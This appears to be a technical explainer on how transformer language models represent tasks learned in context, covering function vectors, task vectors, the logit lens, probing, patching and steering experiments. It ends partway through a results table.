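# What a transformer's outputs reveal about how it represents a task

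## How a transformer holds a task it has been shown by example

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Training fixes the network's weights. A model with fixed weights can nevertheless take up a new task from the text in front of it, as this prompt illustrates:

> hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, big →

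When a prompt gives three examples of a word paired with its opposite, then the word "big", a capable model continues with "small", even though the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. Performing a task inferred from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Each worked pair is a demonstration, and the new input, "big", is the query.

Without the three pairs, the prompt is zero-shot, and "big →" could continue with a synonym, a comparative or a French translation. So once the model has processed the last arrow, its internal state must depend on the task. The task representation is whatever part of that state makes the model perform one task and not another. What does it consist of, and could an observer work that out from the model's outputs? The answer "small" alone is weak evidence, because a model that merely named another size word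 could also have given it.

### Hidden states and the words they decode to

For every token position the model keeps a vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds its contribution to it. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters on which much of the early work rests, has 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

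$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions into the current one. Only attention heads do this, so any information that reaches the final arrow from "hot → cold" has come through them. Many papers call the running sum the residual stream.

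After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

Nothing prevents a researcher from applying the unembedding earlier. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist did so with GPT-2 in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and named the technique the logit lens. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), with LN for the model's final normalisation step and $W_U$ for the unembedding, the lens gives

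$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

In GPT-2, the early layers sometimes decoded to nonsense, the next ones to words of roughly the right kind, and the middle layers often to something close to the final prediction. The post that introduced the logit lens cautioned that it reveals only part of what the hidden states contain. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it appears to work, a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. A vector that decodes to nonsense may therefore still contain a lot of information.

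The lens also works on any vector of the right length, such as the output of a single head. The interpretation is then looser, because the model never passes that vector by itself to the unembedding.

### Three kinds of evidence from the output side

The simplest evidence is the model's answers. An experimenter can vary the query, count how often the model produces the right antonym, and look at the kind of mistake it makes, all without access to the model's internals.

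Decoding an internal vector into words gives a different sort of evidence. When Todd and colleagues decoded a vector that makes GPT-J name capital cities, the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". These words all belong to the task's output vocabulary, the set of possible answers. Although this evidence consists of output tokens, getting it requires examining the model's internals, and the model may never print those words.

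Then there is the full next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to each of GPT-J's roughly 50,000 tokens. It contains the runners-up as well as the winner. Two models may both answer "small" while one ranks "little" next and the other ranks "large". The usual measure of how far a distribution $Q$ lies from a distribution $P$ is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

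which is zero when the two are equal.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much more information a model's output distribution contains than its answer, using models that take images as well as text. They showed a model a scene and asked, for instance, whether it contained a blue sphere. The model's one-word reply carries a single bit. The logits of "Yes" and "No" mostly added information that bears on the reply, such as how much noise the experimenters had put on the image. With more of the top logits, classifiers could recover the size and material of the sphere, which nobody had asked about. With the hidden states, they could recover nearly every attribute of the scene, including background objects. The experiment used pictures rather than demonstrated tasks, so only the ordering carries over, with the least information in the answer,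 more in the logits and the most in the hidden states.

In principle, the full distribution reveals even more. Its roughly 50,000 probabilities are all computed from a final hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so anyone who knows the unembedding could usually solve for that state, apart from what the normalisation removes. But the vectors that researchers have identified as task representations are in the early and middle layers, and the network does much computation between those layers and the final hidden state.

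### Probing, patching and injection

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states. To probe for the antonym task, a researcher collects hidden states from prompts for several tasks, labels each with its task, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) counts this as a main limitation of the method, because the model and the probe learn separately and may rely on different features. Accuracy may also reflect the probe more than the model. One control the paper describes trains the probe on the same inputs with random labels, which it can fit only by memorising, and subtracts that score from the real one.

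Activation patching tests whether a component has a causal role by replacing its activation with the value from another run and measuring the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves the model's activations on the Louvre sentence, runs the model on the Colosseum sentence with one activation overwritten by its saved value, and checks whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". When one prompt is intact and the other corrupted, copying an activation from the intact run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do the same job alone, corrupting one of them changes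 nothing, so a researcher who only patches corrupted activations into the intact run will overlook both. Patching also locates only the components that handle the difference between the chosen prompts.

Injection, or steering, means adding a vector to the hidden state (or substituting one) while the model runs, to see what behaviour it causes. If a vector makes the model produce antonyms when the prompt contains no demonstrations, then that vector, at that strength and in that place, is sufficient for the behaviour. This does not show whether the model relies on anything like it in ordinary operation. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore separate four claims about a feature: that it is associated with a behaviour, that it controls the behaviour, that it is sufficient for it, and that the model uses it. A probe can show association, and injection can show control.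 For sufficiency, they set a stricter test than most injection studies do, requiring that the value the feature takes on natural inputs reproduce the behaviour when copied into a matched prompt. For use, either removing that value must weaken the behaviour, or restoring it must undo the effect of an earlier edit. In Gemma 2 2B, they examined a published feature that responds to unfamiliar names. It made the model decline to answer when pushed far beyond its natural range, but had little effect within that range.

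Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a similar gap for function vectors. They scrambled the answers in a prompt's demonstrations, then measured the gain from overwriting the final position's hidden state, at one layer and all later ones, with its values from the intact prompt. Injecting a function vector instead produced 54% of that gain in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model. But the vector was 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical difference between the two prompts at that layer, and when they shrank it to that size, the effect fell below 2%. They tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common the gap is. They do show that a successful injection doesn't always reproduce the model's own state.

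### How to extract a function vector

Todd and colleagues start from the fact that only attention heads can bring the demonstrations to the last token, and look for the heads that matter most. For each task $t$ they build a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts, each with ten correct demonstrations and a query, and keep to prompts that the model answers correctly. They record the output of every head at the last token and average it over the prompts:

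$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then make 25 further prompts per task with shuffled labels. The antonym prompt might become "hot → late, tall → cold, early → short, big →". The model runs on such a prompt $\tilde p$ while the researchers replace the output of a single head with its average from the correct prompts. The causal indirect effect (CIE) of the head is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y_q$, where $f(\cdot)[y_q]$ stands for the probability the model gives that answer:

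$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y_q] - f(\tilde p)[y_q]$$

Suppose "small" has probability 0.10 after the shuffled prompt and 0.16 once the head's output has been replaced. The head's effect on this prompt is then 0.06. Averaging over all shuffled prompts and all tasks (18 of them for GPT-J) gives each head a single score, by which Todd and colleagues rank the heads. GPT-J has 448, and they keep the top ten, because for most tasks further heads brought little improvement. Larger models need more: 20 for the smallest Llama 2 and 100 for the largest. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of the selected heads $\mathcal{A}$:

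$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The ten heads are the same for every task; only their average outputs differ. To test the vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the hidden state at the last token, $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$, about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 in GPT-J). This makes the model perform the task on more than half of the zero-shot queries.

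Shuffled prompts break the pairing of inputs with answers but still show the answers. They therefore permit task recognition (identifying the set of possible answers) but hinder task learning (working out which input goes with which answer). GPT-J still answered 39.1% of queries correctly after shuffled demonstrations, against 5.5% with none, on average over six tasks. A head that supplied only the set of possible answers would add little to a prompt that already shows them, so the ranking should favour heads that contribute something more. The vector, however, sums everything the chosen heads output on correct prompts, including the possible answers.

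Researchers have since varied this method. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, compute a function vector from a single prompt instead of averaging across prompts. They find that this vector is very nearly a weighted sum of one vector per demonstration, each computed with the last token allowed to attend only to that demonstration and the query. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaces the causal search by picking the heads whose output on task prompts differs most from their output on ordinary text. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) adds a sign to the selection to distinguish heads that support the right answer from task-sensitive heads that suppress it.

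### How to extract a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, arrived at a simpler procedure independently; Todd and colleagues note that the two preprints appeared on the same day. Hendel and colleagues propose that in-context learning splits into two stages. The early layers compress the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta(S)$, and the later layers apply that vector to the query $x$:

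$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

where $T$ is the whole transformer. To test this they have to keep the stages apart, for in an ordinary run the early layers can read the query and the later layers can still read the demonstrations. They solve the first problem with a dummy query. The model reads the demonstrations followed by an arbitrary input, say "plum →", and the hidden state at the final arrow after layer $L$ becomes the task vector. That vector cannot depend on the real query, which the model has not yet seen. The researchers then start a fresh run on the real query and an arrow alone, "big →", and at layer $L$ overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the task vector. The later layers now have no demonstrations to consult. Hendel and colleagues try each layer on a separate set of examples and keep the best one, which lies at an intermediate depth.

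Across 18 tasks with one-token answers, and models including GPT-J, LLaMA and Pythia, the procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the task vector, the models reached 10 to 20%. Shih and colleagues also moved a natural hidden state at a single layer, but saw almost no effect. This may be because their prompts still contained scrambled demonstrations that later layers could use, but Hendel and colleagues' task vectors prevailed even over demonstrations of a different task. The choice of layer may be the better explanation, since Shih and colleagues picked theirs for how well function vectors steer the model there.

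The two kinds of vector differ in content. A task vector is everything the hidden state holds at one position and layer, traces of the dummy query included, and it replaces what was there. A function vector holds only the contribution of a few selected heads, averaged over many prompts, and the researcher adds it to what is there. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "task vector" means a difference between two sets of model weights, which is unrelated.)

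### Three views of what the vectors are

One view is that a task representation mainly encodes the possible answers. The antonym vector, for example, would make a certain class of words more likely, and the query would determine which of them the model outputs. A second view is that the representation points to a procedure that later layers carry out, much as a function's name in a computer program calls code stored elsewhere. A third view is that a task has no single internal representation. In support of this view, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that the heads that most strongly cause a model to perform a task are almost entirely different from those that encode the task's concept in the same way across prompt formats.

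## The view that a task representation mainly encodes the possible answers

On this view, the demonstrations mostly narrow down which words could be an answer, and the query does the rest. The zero-shot prompt "France →" already makes many words connected with France more likely, such as "Paris", "French" and "wine". If a task representation also raises the logits of capital cities, "Paris" comes out on top, because it gains from both. For a query $x$ and a candidate word $y$, the idea is roughly

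$$\mathrm{logit}(y) \approx s_{\text{task}}(y) + s_{\text{query}}(x, y)$$

where the task's contribution is the same for every query. This requires no stored procedure for finding capitals. But the scheme cannot separate two tasks that share an output vocabulary. Synonyms of adjectives are adjectives, and so are their antonyms, so raising the logits of adjectives would not make a model continue "big" with "small" rather than "large".

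### Demonstrations with wrong labels

The view owes much to a surprising result about model behaviour. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the label of every demonstration in classification and multiple-choice tasks with one drawn at random from the permitted labels. In a task of judging whether reviews are positive or negative, for example, a prompt might label a glowing review negative. Across 26 datasets and six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

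Using random English words as labels lowered models' scores by 5 to 16 points more than using random labels from the permitted set. The exception was a reversed set-up in which the model scores how probable the input is given each label. There the loss was at most 2 points, presumably because the model never has to produce a label. The set of labels therefore seemed to matter more than how they were paired with inputs. The inputs also mattered. When Min and colleagues replaced the demonstrations' inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, most of the models they tried lost 3 to 16 points.

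Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned this contrast into the distinction between task recognition and task learning. In their definition, a model that only recognises tasks ignores which input goes with which label:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

With random labels, a model can only recognize the task. To isolate learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary digits, letters or other symbols and reassigned these for every prompt, so that the model could work out what each one meant only from the inputs it was paired with. They ran both tests on 16 classification datasets with the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations, and even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points after eight demonstrations. With arbitrary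 symbols, small models did poorly and large ones improved steadily. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct, natural labels. Recognition and learning may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

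Recognition in this sense covers more than identifying the possible answers. A model that reads film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" may recognize the whole task of sentiment analysis, including the way of judging reviews that it acquired in training. Good performance with random labels therefore fits a representation that points to a stored procedure as well as it fits one that mainly encodes the possible answers. Pan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about learning. What looks like learning in a large model might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern in the demonstrations to a concept from its training.

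A harder test is to swap the labels. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive", but scored the answers against the true labels. The inputs and the set of labels stay the same, so by the equation above a model that only recognises tasks should not change its answers. Small models hardly changed theirs, but the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% that guessing would give, because it followed the swapped pairing. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

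Fine-tuning on instructions raised the accuracy of Google's smallest PaLM model by 9.6 points when the labels were unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". But when the labels were swapped, instruction-tuned PaLM models of all sizes failed to fall below chance, while the accuracy of untuned ones dropped as low as 31%.

Some of the large models of 2022 must therefore have represented more than the set of possible answers. For GPT-J, the source of much of the evidence on function vectors, the effect of wrong labels depends on the task. When the labels were always wrong, it kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification. The loss was much larger on the six word tasks that Todd and colleagues used, such as antonyms and capitals. After demonstrations with shuffled answers, GPT-J failed on about three fifths of the queries that it answers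 correctly after intact ones. A model that knows only the possible answers can guess correctly about half the time when there are two labels, but much less often when there are hundreds of possible words, so results from classification tend to make the answer-set view look stronger than it is.

### The words that function vectors decode to

More direct support comes from applying the unembedding to the function vectors themselves. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues list the five most probable tokens for each of the six tasks:

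| Task | Top decoded tokens | Possible answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid | Yes |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones | Yes |
| Present to past | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed | Yes |
| Capitalise | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container | Yes |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy | Some |
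| English to French | "masc", "embr" and stray characters | No |

In four of the six tasks, the decoded words are what the view predicts. They are also to be expected because the heads that make up the vector attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations.

Antonym is less clear. "Wrong" and "lesser" could be answers, but "counterpart" and "negate" are closer to the idea of reversal than to any typical answer. The task's answers are so varied that they may not form a recognisable class. The nonsense for French may come from GPT-J's tokeniser, which splits many French words into fragments, so a vector that favours French words would decode to pieces of them. Both explanations are guesses, and both tasks are difficult for the view because each vector makes GPT-J perform its task on almost half of zero-shot queries without clearly decoding to the answers.

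Even decodings that look right are limited evidence. The effect is particularly strong in GPT-J, so it may not hold in newer models. Although Todd and colleagues could decode the answers from a vector, they usually could not rebuild a working vector from its top 100 decoded words.

### Heads that favour the answer set and heads that choose within it

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, offer a mechanism by looking for attention heads that promote the possible answers as a group and others that promote the right answer over the rest.

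If $a$ is a head's output at the last token and $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding for label $y$, the head contributes $u_y \cdot a$ to that label's logit, leaving normalisation aside. Now put the vectors $u_y$ of all the labels into the columns of a matrix $U$. The labels span a subspace, and the matrix that projects onto it is

$$P = U(U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top$$

This splits the head's output into $Pa$, which lies in the subspace, and a remainder at right angles to every $u_y$. The remainder adds nothing to any label's logit, so everything the head does directly to the labels is in $Pa$. The recognition score is its length:

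$$\mathrm{TR}(a) = \|Pa\|$$

A simpler score would add up the logits a head gives the labels. Yang and colleagues prefer the subspace because it should also cover related words that are not in the prompt. They checked this by relabelling reviews as "favourable" and "unfavourable". In five of six models, removing heads chosen by the subspace score for the old labels did more harm than removing heads chosen by the simpler score.

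To find heads that choose among the labels, let $\delta$ be the unembedding vector of the correct label $y^*$ minus the average of the vectors of the wrong ones. The learning score is

$$\mathrm{TL}(a) = \frac{a \cdot \delta}{\|Pa\|} = \|\delta\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $Pa$ and $\delta$. The second equality holds because $\delta$ lies in the label subspace, so that $a \cdot \delta = Pa \cdot \delta$. The division removes the size of the head's contribution and leaves only its direction: how squarely the head pushes towards the right label and away from the wrong ones.

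A made-up example shows how the scores differ. Suppose that the unembedding vectors of "positive", "negative" and "banana" have length one and are at right angles, and that "positive" is correct. Two heads make these contributions:

| | positive | negative | banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Head B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Head A has a recognition score of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ and a learning score of 0. Head B scores 1 on both measures. The highest possible learning score here is about 1.4. Together, the two heads produce "positive". Without head A, the model answers "banana", and without head B, it guesses between the two labels.

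Yang and colleagues computed these scores in six models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Yi families, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They used seven classification datasets and put eight demonstrations in each prompt. For each score, they selected the top 3% of heads, which is about 30 of the 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

The recognition heads overlap strongly with induction heads, which researchers had long linked to in-context learning. An induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and copies information from them. At the last colon of a prompt, it reads the labels that followed earlier colons. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning, which is no better than chance. Some of this overlap follows from the definitions, because Yang and colleagues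 identified induction heads by how much they attend to the labels, and a head that reads labels is a natural candidate for writing label-like output. The learning heads attend mostly to the query.

The removal experiments are stronger evidence because the model could answer with any word, so they show how often it stays within the label set. Before any heads were removed, Llama 3 8B's answers were in the set almost 100% of the time. Removing the top recognition heads cut this to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced answers within the set by only about 10%. As in the example, the model without these heads mostly picks a permitted label, but often the wrong one.

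Yang and colleagues then changed the prompt to disable each ability separately. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstrations' texts, the learning heads became almost irrelevant, while removing the recognition heads still severely hurt performance. Replacing the labels with digits instead made the recognition heads, which had promoted "positive" and "negative", matter little. This fits poorly with the finding that, in the Llama models, recognition heads chosen on film reviews were also essential for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the labels are "true" and "false". If these heads serve many label sets, it is unclear why they matter so little when the labels are digits.

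### Why adding the answer set restores performance

The same framework gives a reason why injected vectors work. Zero-shot accuracy was above 20% in the two Qwen models and considerably lower in the other four, while guessing among the permitted labels would have scored about 40%. The models did worse than guessing because they tended to answer with words outside the permitted set, so on Yang and colleagues' account their main problem was recognition. Min and colleagues could not have seen this problem because they compared only the probabilities of permitted labels.

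To measure it, Yang and colleagues use the share of a hidden state $h$ that lies in the label subspace:

$$\cos(h, Ph) = \frac{\|Ph\|}{\|h\|}$$

They built one vector from the recognition heads and another from the learning heads by summing the heads' average outputs, as Todd and colleagues do, and added them to the hidden state halfway through the model. The recognition vector brought zero-shot accuracy back to roughly the level of ordinary in-context learning and moved the hidden state towards the label subspace. The learning vector helped less. It widened the gap between the right label and the wrong ones but did not move the state towards the subspace. On this account, a function vector or task vector works by restoring alignment with the set of answers, after which the model can use its existing ability to read the query.

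The increase in alignment is weak evidence, because the recognition score selects heads whose outputs lie in that subspace. The recovery in accuracy is more informative, but the comparison is biased against the learning heads. Their output should point towards "positive" for one query and "negative" for the next, so averaging over many queries would largely cancel it. The averaged vector can keep what the queries share, such as the set of labels, but little of what differs between them.

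In Llama 3 8B, the top recognition heads are on average in layer 26 of 32, whereas the learning heads and induction heads are around layer 17. Todd and colleagues' most influential heads in GPT-J are in the early and middle layers. A score based on the unembedding may favour late heads, which write almost directly to the output. If so, the recognition heads could be expressing a task that earlier layers had already identified in some other form. Yang and colleagues use the logits to explain why the learning heads come before the recognition heads. The right label has a higher logit than the wrong ones after a few layers, but the labels as a group don't score higher than other words until much later.

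The learning heads give considerable support to the rival view that a task representation points to a procedure. Choosing the right label is part of performing the task, and these heads do it separately from the heads that promote the set of possible answers. They matter more when the possible answers have no clear limit. Yang and colleagues asked models to write a short positive or negative film review and had another language model rate the reviews from 0 to 10. In most models, injecting the vector from the learning heads improved the reviews more than injecting the one from the recognition heads, though in Yi-34B injection made the reviews worse. The same advantage appeared with book reviews, which had a much wider range of sentiment labels. Even in classification, the two vectors did equally well in the Qwen models, which had a smaller recognition deficit to repair.

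### A task vector as one blended demonstration

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain the decoded answers differently. They conjecture that a task vector acts as a single demonstration that combines all the demonstrations in the prompt.

They derive this from a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. The model sees pairs of vectors related by an unknown matrix, $y_i = Wx_i$, and must predict the output for a new $x$. Earlier theoretical work had shown that one well-trained attention layer predicts, up to a constant factor,

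$$\hat y = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Each demonstrated output counts in proportion to how closely its input resembles the query. In effect, the layer estimates $W$ by the sum of the matrices $y_i x_i^\top$. Dong and colleagues add a blank token between each input and output to stand for the arrow. They prove that training can then settle where the first layer fills each arrow with a weighted sum of the demonstrations:

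$$(\bar x, \bar y) = \left(\sum_i \beta_i x_i,\; \sum_i \beta_i y_i\right)$$

Small models trained for the paper developed weights of this form. The paper also reports that, in Llama, the last arrow draws broadly on the demonstrated outputs just before the layer where injecting a task vector works best.

This account explains why task vectors decode to answers. In the simplified model, one half of the hidden state holds inputs and the other half holds outputs, and the final layer reads only the outputs. Given a blend of demonstrations, the final layer returns $\bar y$, a mixture of their answers. A task vector for capitals would therefore decode to capitals even though it holds just as much information about countries. If real models are at all similar, the answers may look like the main content of a task vector only because the unembedding can't read the inputs.

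The account also predicts a limit on what the vector can do. When the vector is injected into a zero-shot prompt, the model has only one demonstration, so its estimate of $W$ becomes $\bar y \bar x^\top$, which has rank one. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can map $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$ only if the two vectors are equal or opposite. If the matrix is $ab^\top$, its outputs are all multiples of $a$, so $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix to both sides gives $y = cx$. Together these equations give $c^2 = 1$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

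To test this, they combined tasks with their inverses. A prompt might read "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". They compared ordinary in-context learning with a task vector in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using ten demonstrations:

| Task | One direction, ordinary | One direction, vector | Both directions, ordinary | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
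| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Present to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonym | – | – | 83% | 73% |

The vector worked well for single directions but failed on most combined tasks. The clearest example is upper and lower case, where the model solved the combined task perfectly from the demonstrations but fell to near chance with the vector. The French result is weaker evidence, since ordinary in-context learning also struggled. The exceptions were copying and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues match to the two permitted cases, $x = y$ and $x = -y$. The match for antonyms assumes that LLaMA represents opposite adjectives by roughly opposite vectors.

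Taken literally, the mathematics rules out too much. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, so it could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" either, yet the task vector did this 91% of the time. The real model must be using information that the simplified one lacks. A looser version of the argument still holds: one demonstration can show a model that it should change a letter's case in one direction, but not in both directions at once.

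Comparing task vectors with single real demonstrations gives this version some support. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, a task vector scored 50.7% on the combined tasks, compared with 44.8% for one ordinary demonstration. On translation, though, the vector scored 73.5% and the demonstration 57.8%, so the blend often helps more than any one example. With four demonstrations in the prompt, placing a vector at every arrow instead of only the last raised accuracy on the combined tasks only slightly, from 70.4% to 72.5%.

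The answer-set view can explain the main failure at least as well. When a task runs in both directions, its possible answers include both upper-case and lower-case letters. If the vector encoded only this set, the query would determine the letter but nothing would determine the case. That fits Dong and colleagues' observation that the model often named the right letter in the wrong case. Antonyms are harder to explain this way. If the vector encoded only a set of adjectives, the query word alone would have to favour its antonym, such as "sad" over "glad" for "happy", often enough to reach 73%.

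## The view that a task representation points to a procedure

Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector refers to a function, triggering a computation in later layers that performs the task. They contrast this with a simpler explanation, that the vector only makes certain words more likely. Either explanation could account for a vector that turns "France" into "Paris", but they differ on what should happen with tasks that share the same possible answers and on where in the network an injected vector should still work.

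### What injected vectors can do

Todd and colleagues tested the function vectors for six tasks on prompts with no demonstrations and on prompts whose demonstrated answers they had shuffled:

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled | Shuffled with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

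The figures count only queries that the model answers correctly after ten intact demonstrations, so 57.5% means the vector recovers a little over half of what the demonstrations achieve. On 34 further tasks, it recovered 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. Results varied widely by task. In GPT-J, the vector for capitals reached 83%, while the one for past tenses reached only 20%.

The results with shuffled demonstrations are hard to explain under the answer-set view. Those prompts already show the model what kind of word to produce, yet the vector more than doubles GPT-J's accuracy.

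The vectors also work in prompts unlike those they came from. Across 20 other question-and-answer formats, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose from 6.2% to 40.0%. Todd and colleagues then tried ordinary sentences, adding the vector at the end of the prompt and at every token the model generated afterwards:

| Sentence to continue | Task | GPT-J | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | Antonym | 1.5% | 55.2% |
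| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | Antonym | 2.4% | 52.7% |
| The word "x", means | Singular to plural | 0.0% | 82.9% |
| The word "x", means | English to French | 0.0% | 51.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | English to French | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| If you ever travel to x, you have to visit | Capital | 23.2% | 70.4% |

In the second row, the vector overrides the plain meaning of the sentence, so GPT-J calls "correct" a synonym for "erroneous". The scoring is lenient because the right word can appear anywhere in the first five tokens, or ten for capitals. With the French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then kept writing in French. A general push towards French would explain this better than a procedure for translating one word.

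Four of GPT-J's vectors had little zero-shot effect: those for giving synonyms, lowercasing a first letter, naming an athlete's sport and judging sentiment. Yet the last two decode very clearly to their possible answers, such as "basketball" and "football", or "positive" and "negative". The French vector decodes to nonsense but works moderately well. So how clearly a vector decodes to the answers is a poor predictor of whether injecting it will make the model perform the task.

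### Cyclic tasks

Word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector, often permit a kind of arithmetic. Subtracting "man" from "woman" and adding the result to "king" gives a vector close to "queen". Perhaps a function vector is just an offset of this sort. Todd and colleagues reply that no offset can produce antonyms, because antonyms run in both directions. Let $w$ be the vector for "big", $w'$ the vector for "small" and $a$ the supposed offset:

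$$w + a = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + a = w$$

Adding the equations gives $2a = 0$, so $a$ is zero and "big" and "small" have the same vector, which is false.

No vector $a$ can meet even the weaker requirement that $w + a$ lie closer to $w'$ than to $w$, and $w' + a$ lie closer to $w$ than to $w'$. The first condition requires $a \cdot (w' - w) > \tfrac{1}{2}\|w' - w\|^2$, and the second requires $a \cdot (w - w') > \tfrac{1}{2}\|w' - w\|^2$. Both products would have to be positive, which is impossible because one is minus the other.

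The proof is sound, but it covers only a vector added to the embedding of a word. An injected function vector is added to a hidden state that the network has computed from the query, and that state may already favour words connected with the query. For example, the model might give "deal" a logit of 3 and "small" a logit of 2 when the query is "big", and give "business" 3 and "big" 2 when the query is "small". Adding a constant vector that raises the logit of every size word by 2 would then make the model answer "small" to "big" and "big" to "small". This works only if each query already favours its antonym over other size words, including itself. That is a strong assumption, but the proof does not rule it out. Dong and colleagues' account of a task vector as one blended demonstration also allows for antonyms, through a map that reverses a vector instead of shifting it.

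### Tasks with the same possible answers

A better test for the answer-set view is a pair of tasks whose answers are the same words. Todd and colleagues built two such tasks, "next item" and "previous item", from days, months, letters and numbers. Every day of the week is the right answer to one query in each task, so a vector that encoded only the possible days would be the same for both. Injected into GPT-J, the two vectors had different effects:

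| Query | GPT-J alone | Next-item vector | Previous-item vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Sunday |
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| December | December | January | November |
| z | z | a | y |
| seven | eight | eight | six |

GPT-J continues "Monday" with "Tuesday" unaided, so the next-item vector doesn't change that answer. The previous-item vector changes it to "Sunday", which is more informative because an equal boost to all the days would have left "Tuesday" as the top answer. These are selected outputs, but both vectors also raised accuracy well above the zero-shot level in GPT-J and in all three sizes of Llama 2.

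Hendel and colleagues obtained a similar result by setting a task vector against demonstrations. They gave a model demonstrations of one task, injected the task vector for another, and counted how often the answer fitted the injected task:

| Demonstrated task | Accuracy without injection | Injected task | Accuracy on injected task |
|---|---|---|---|
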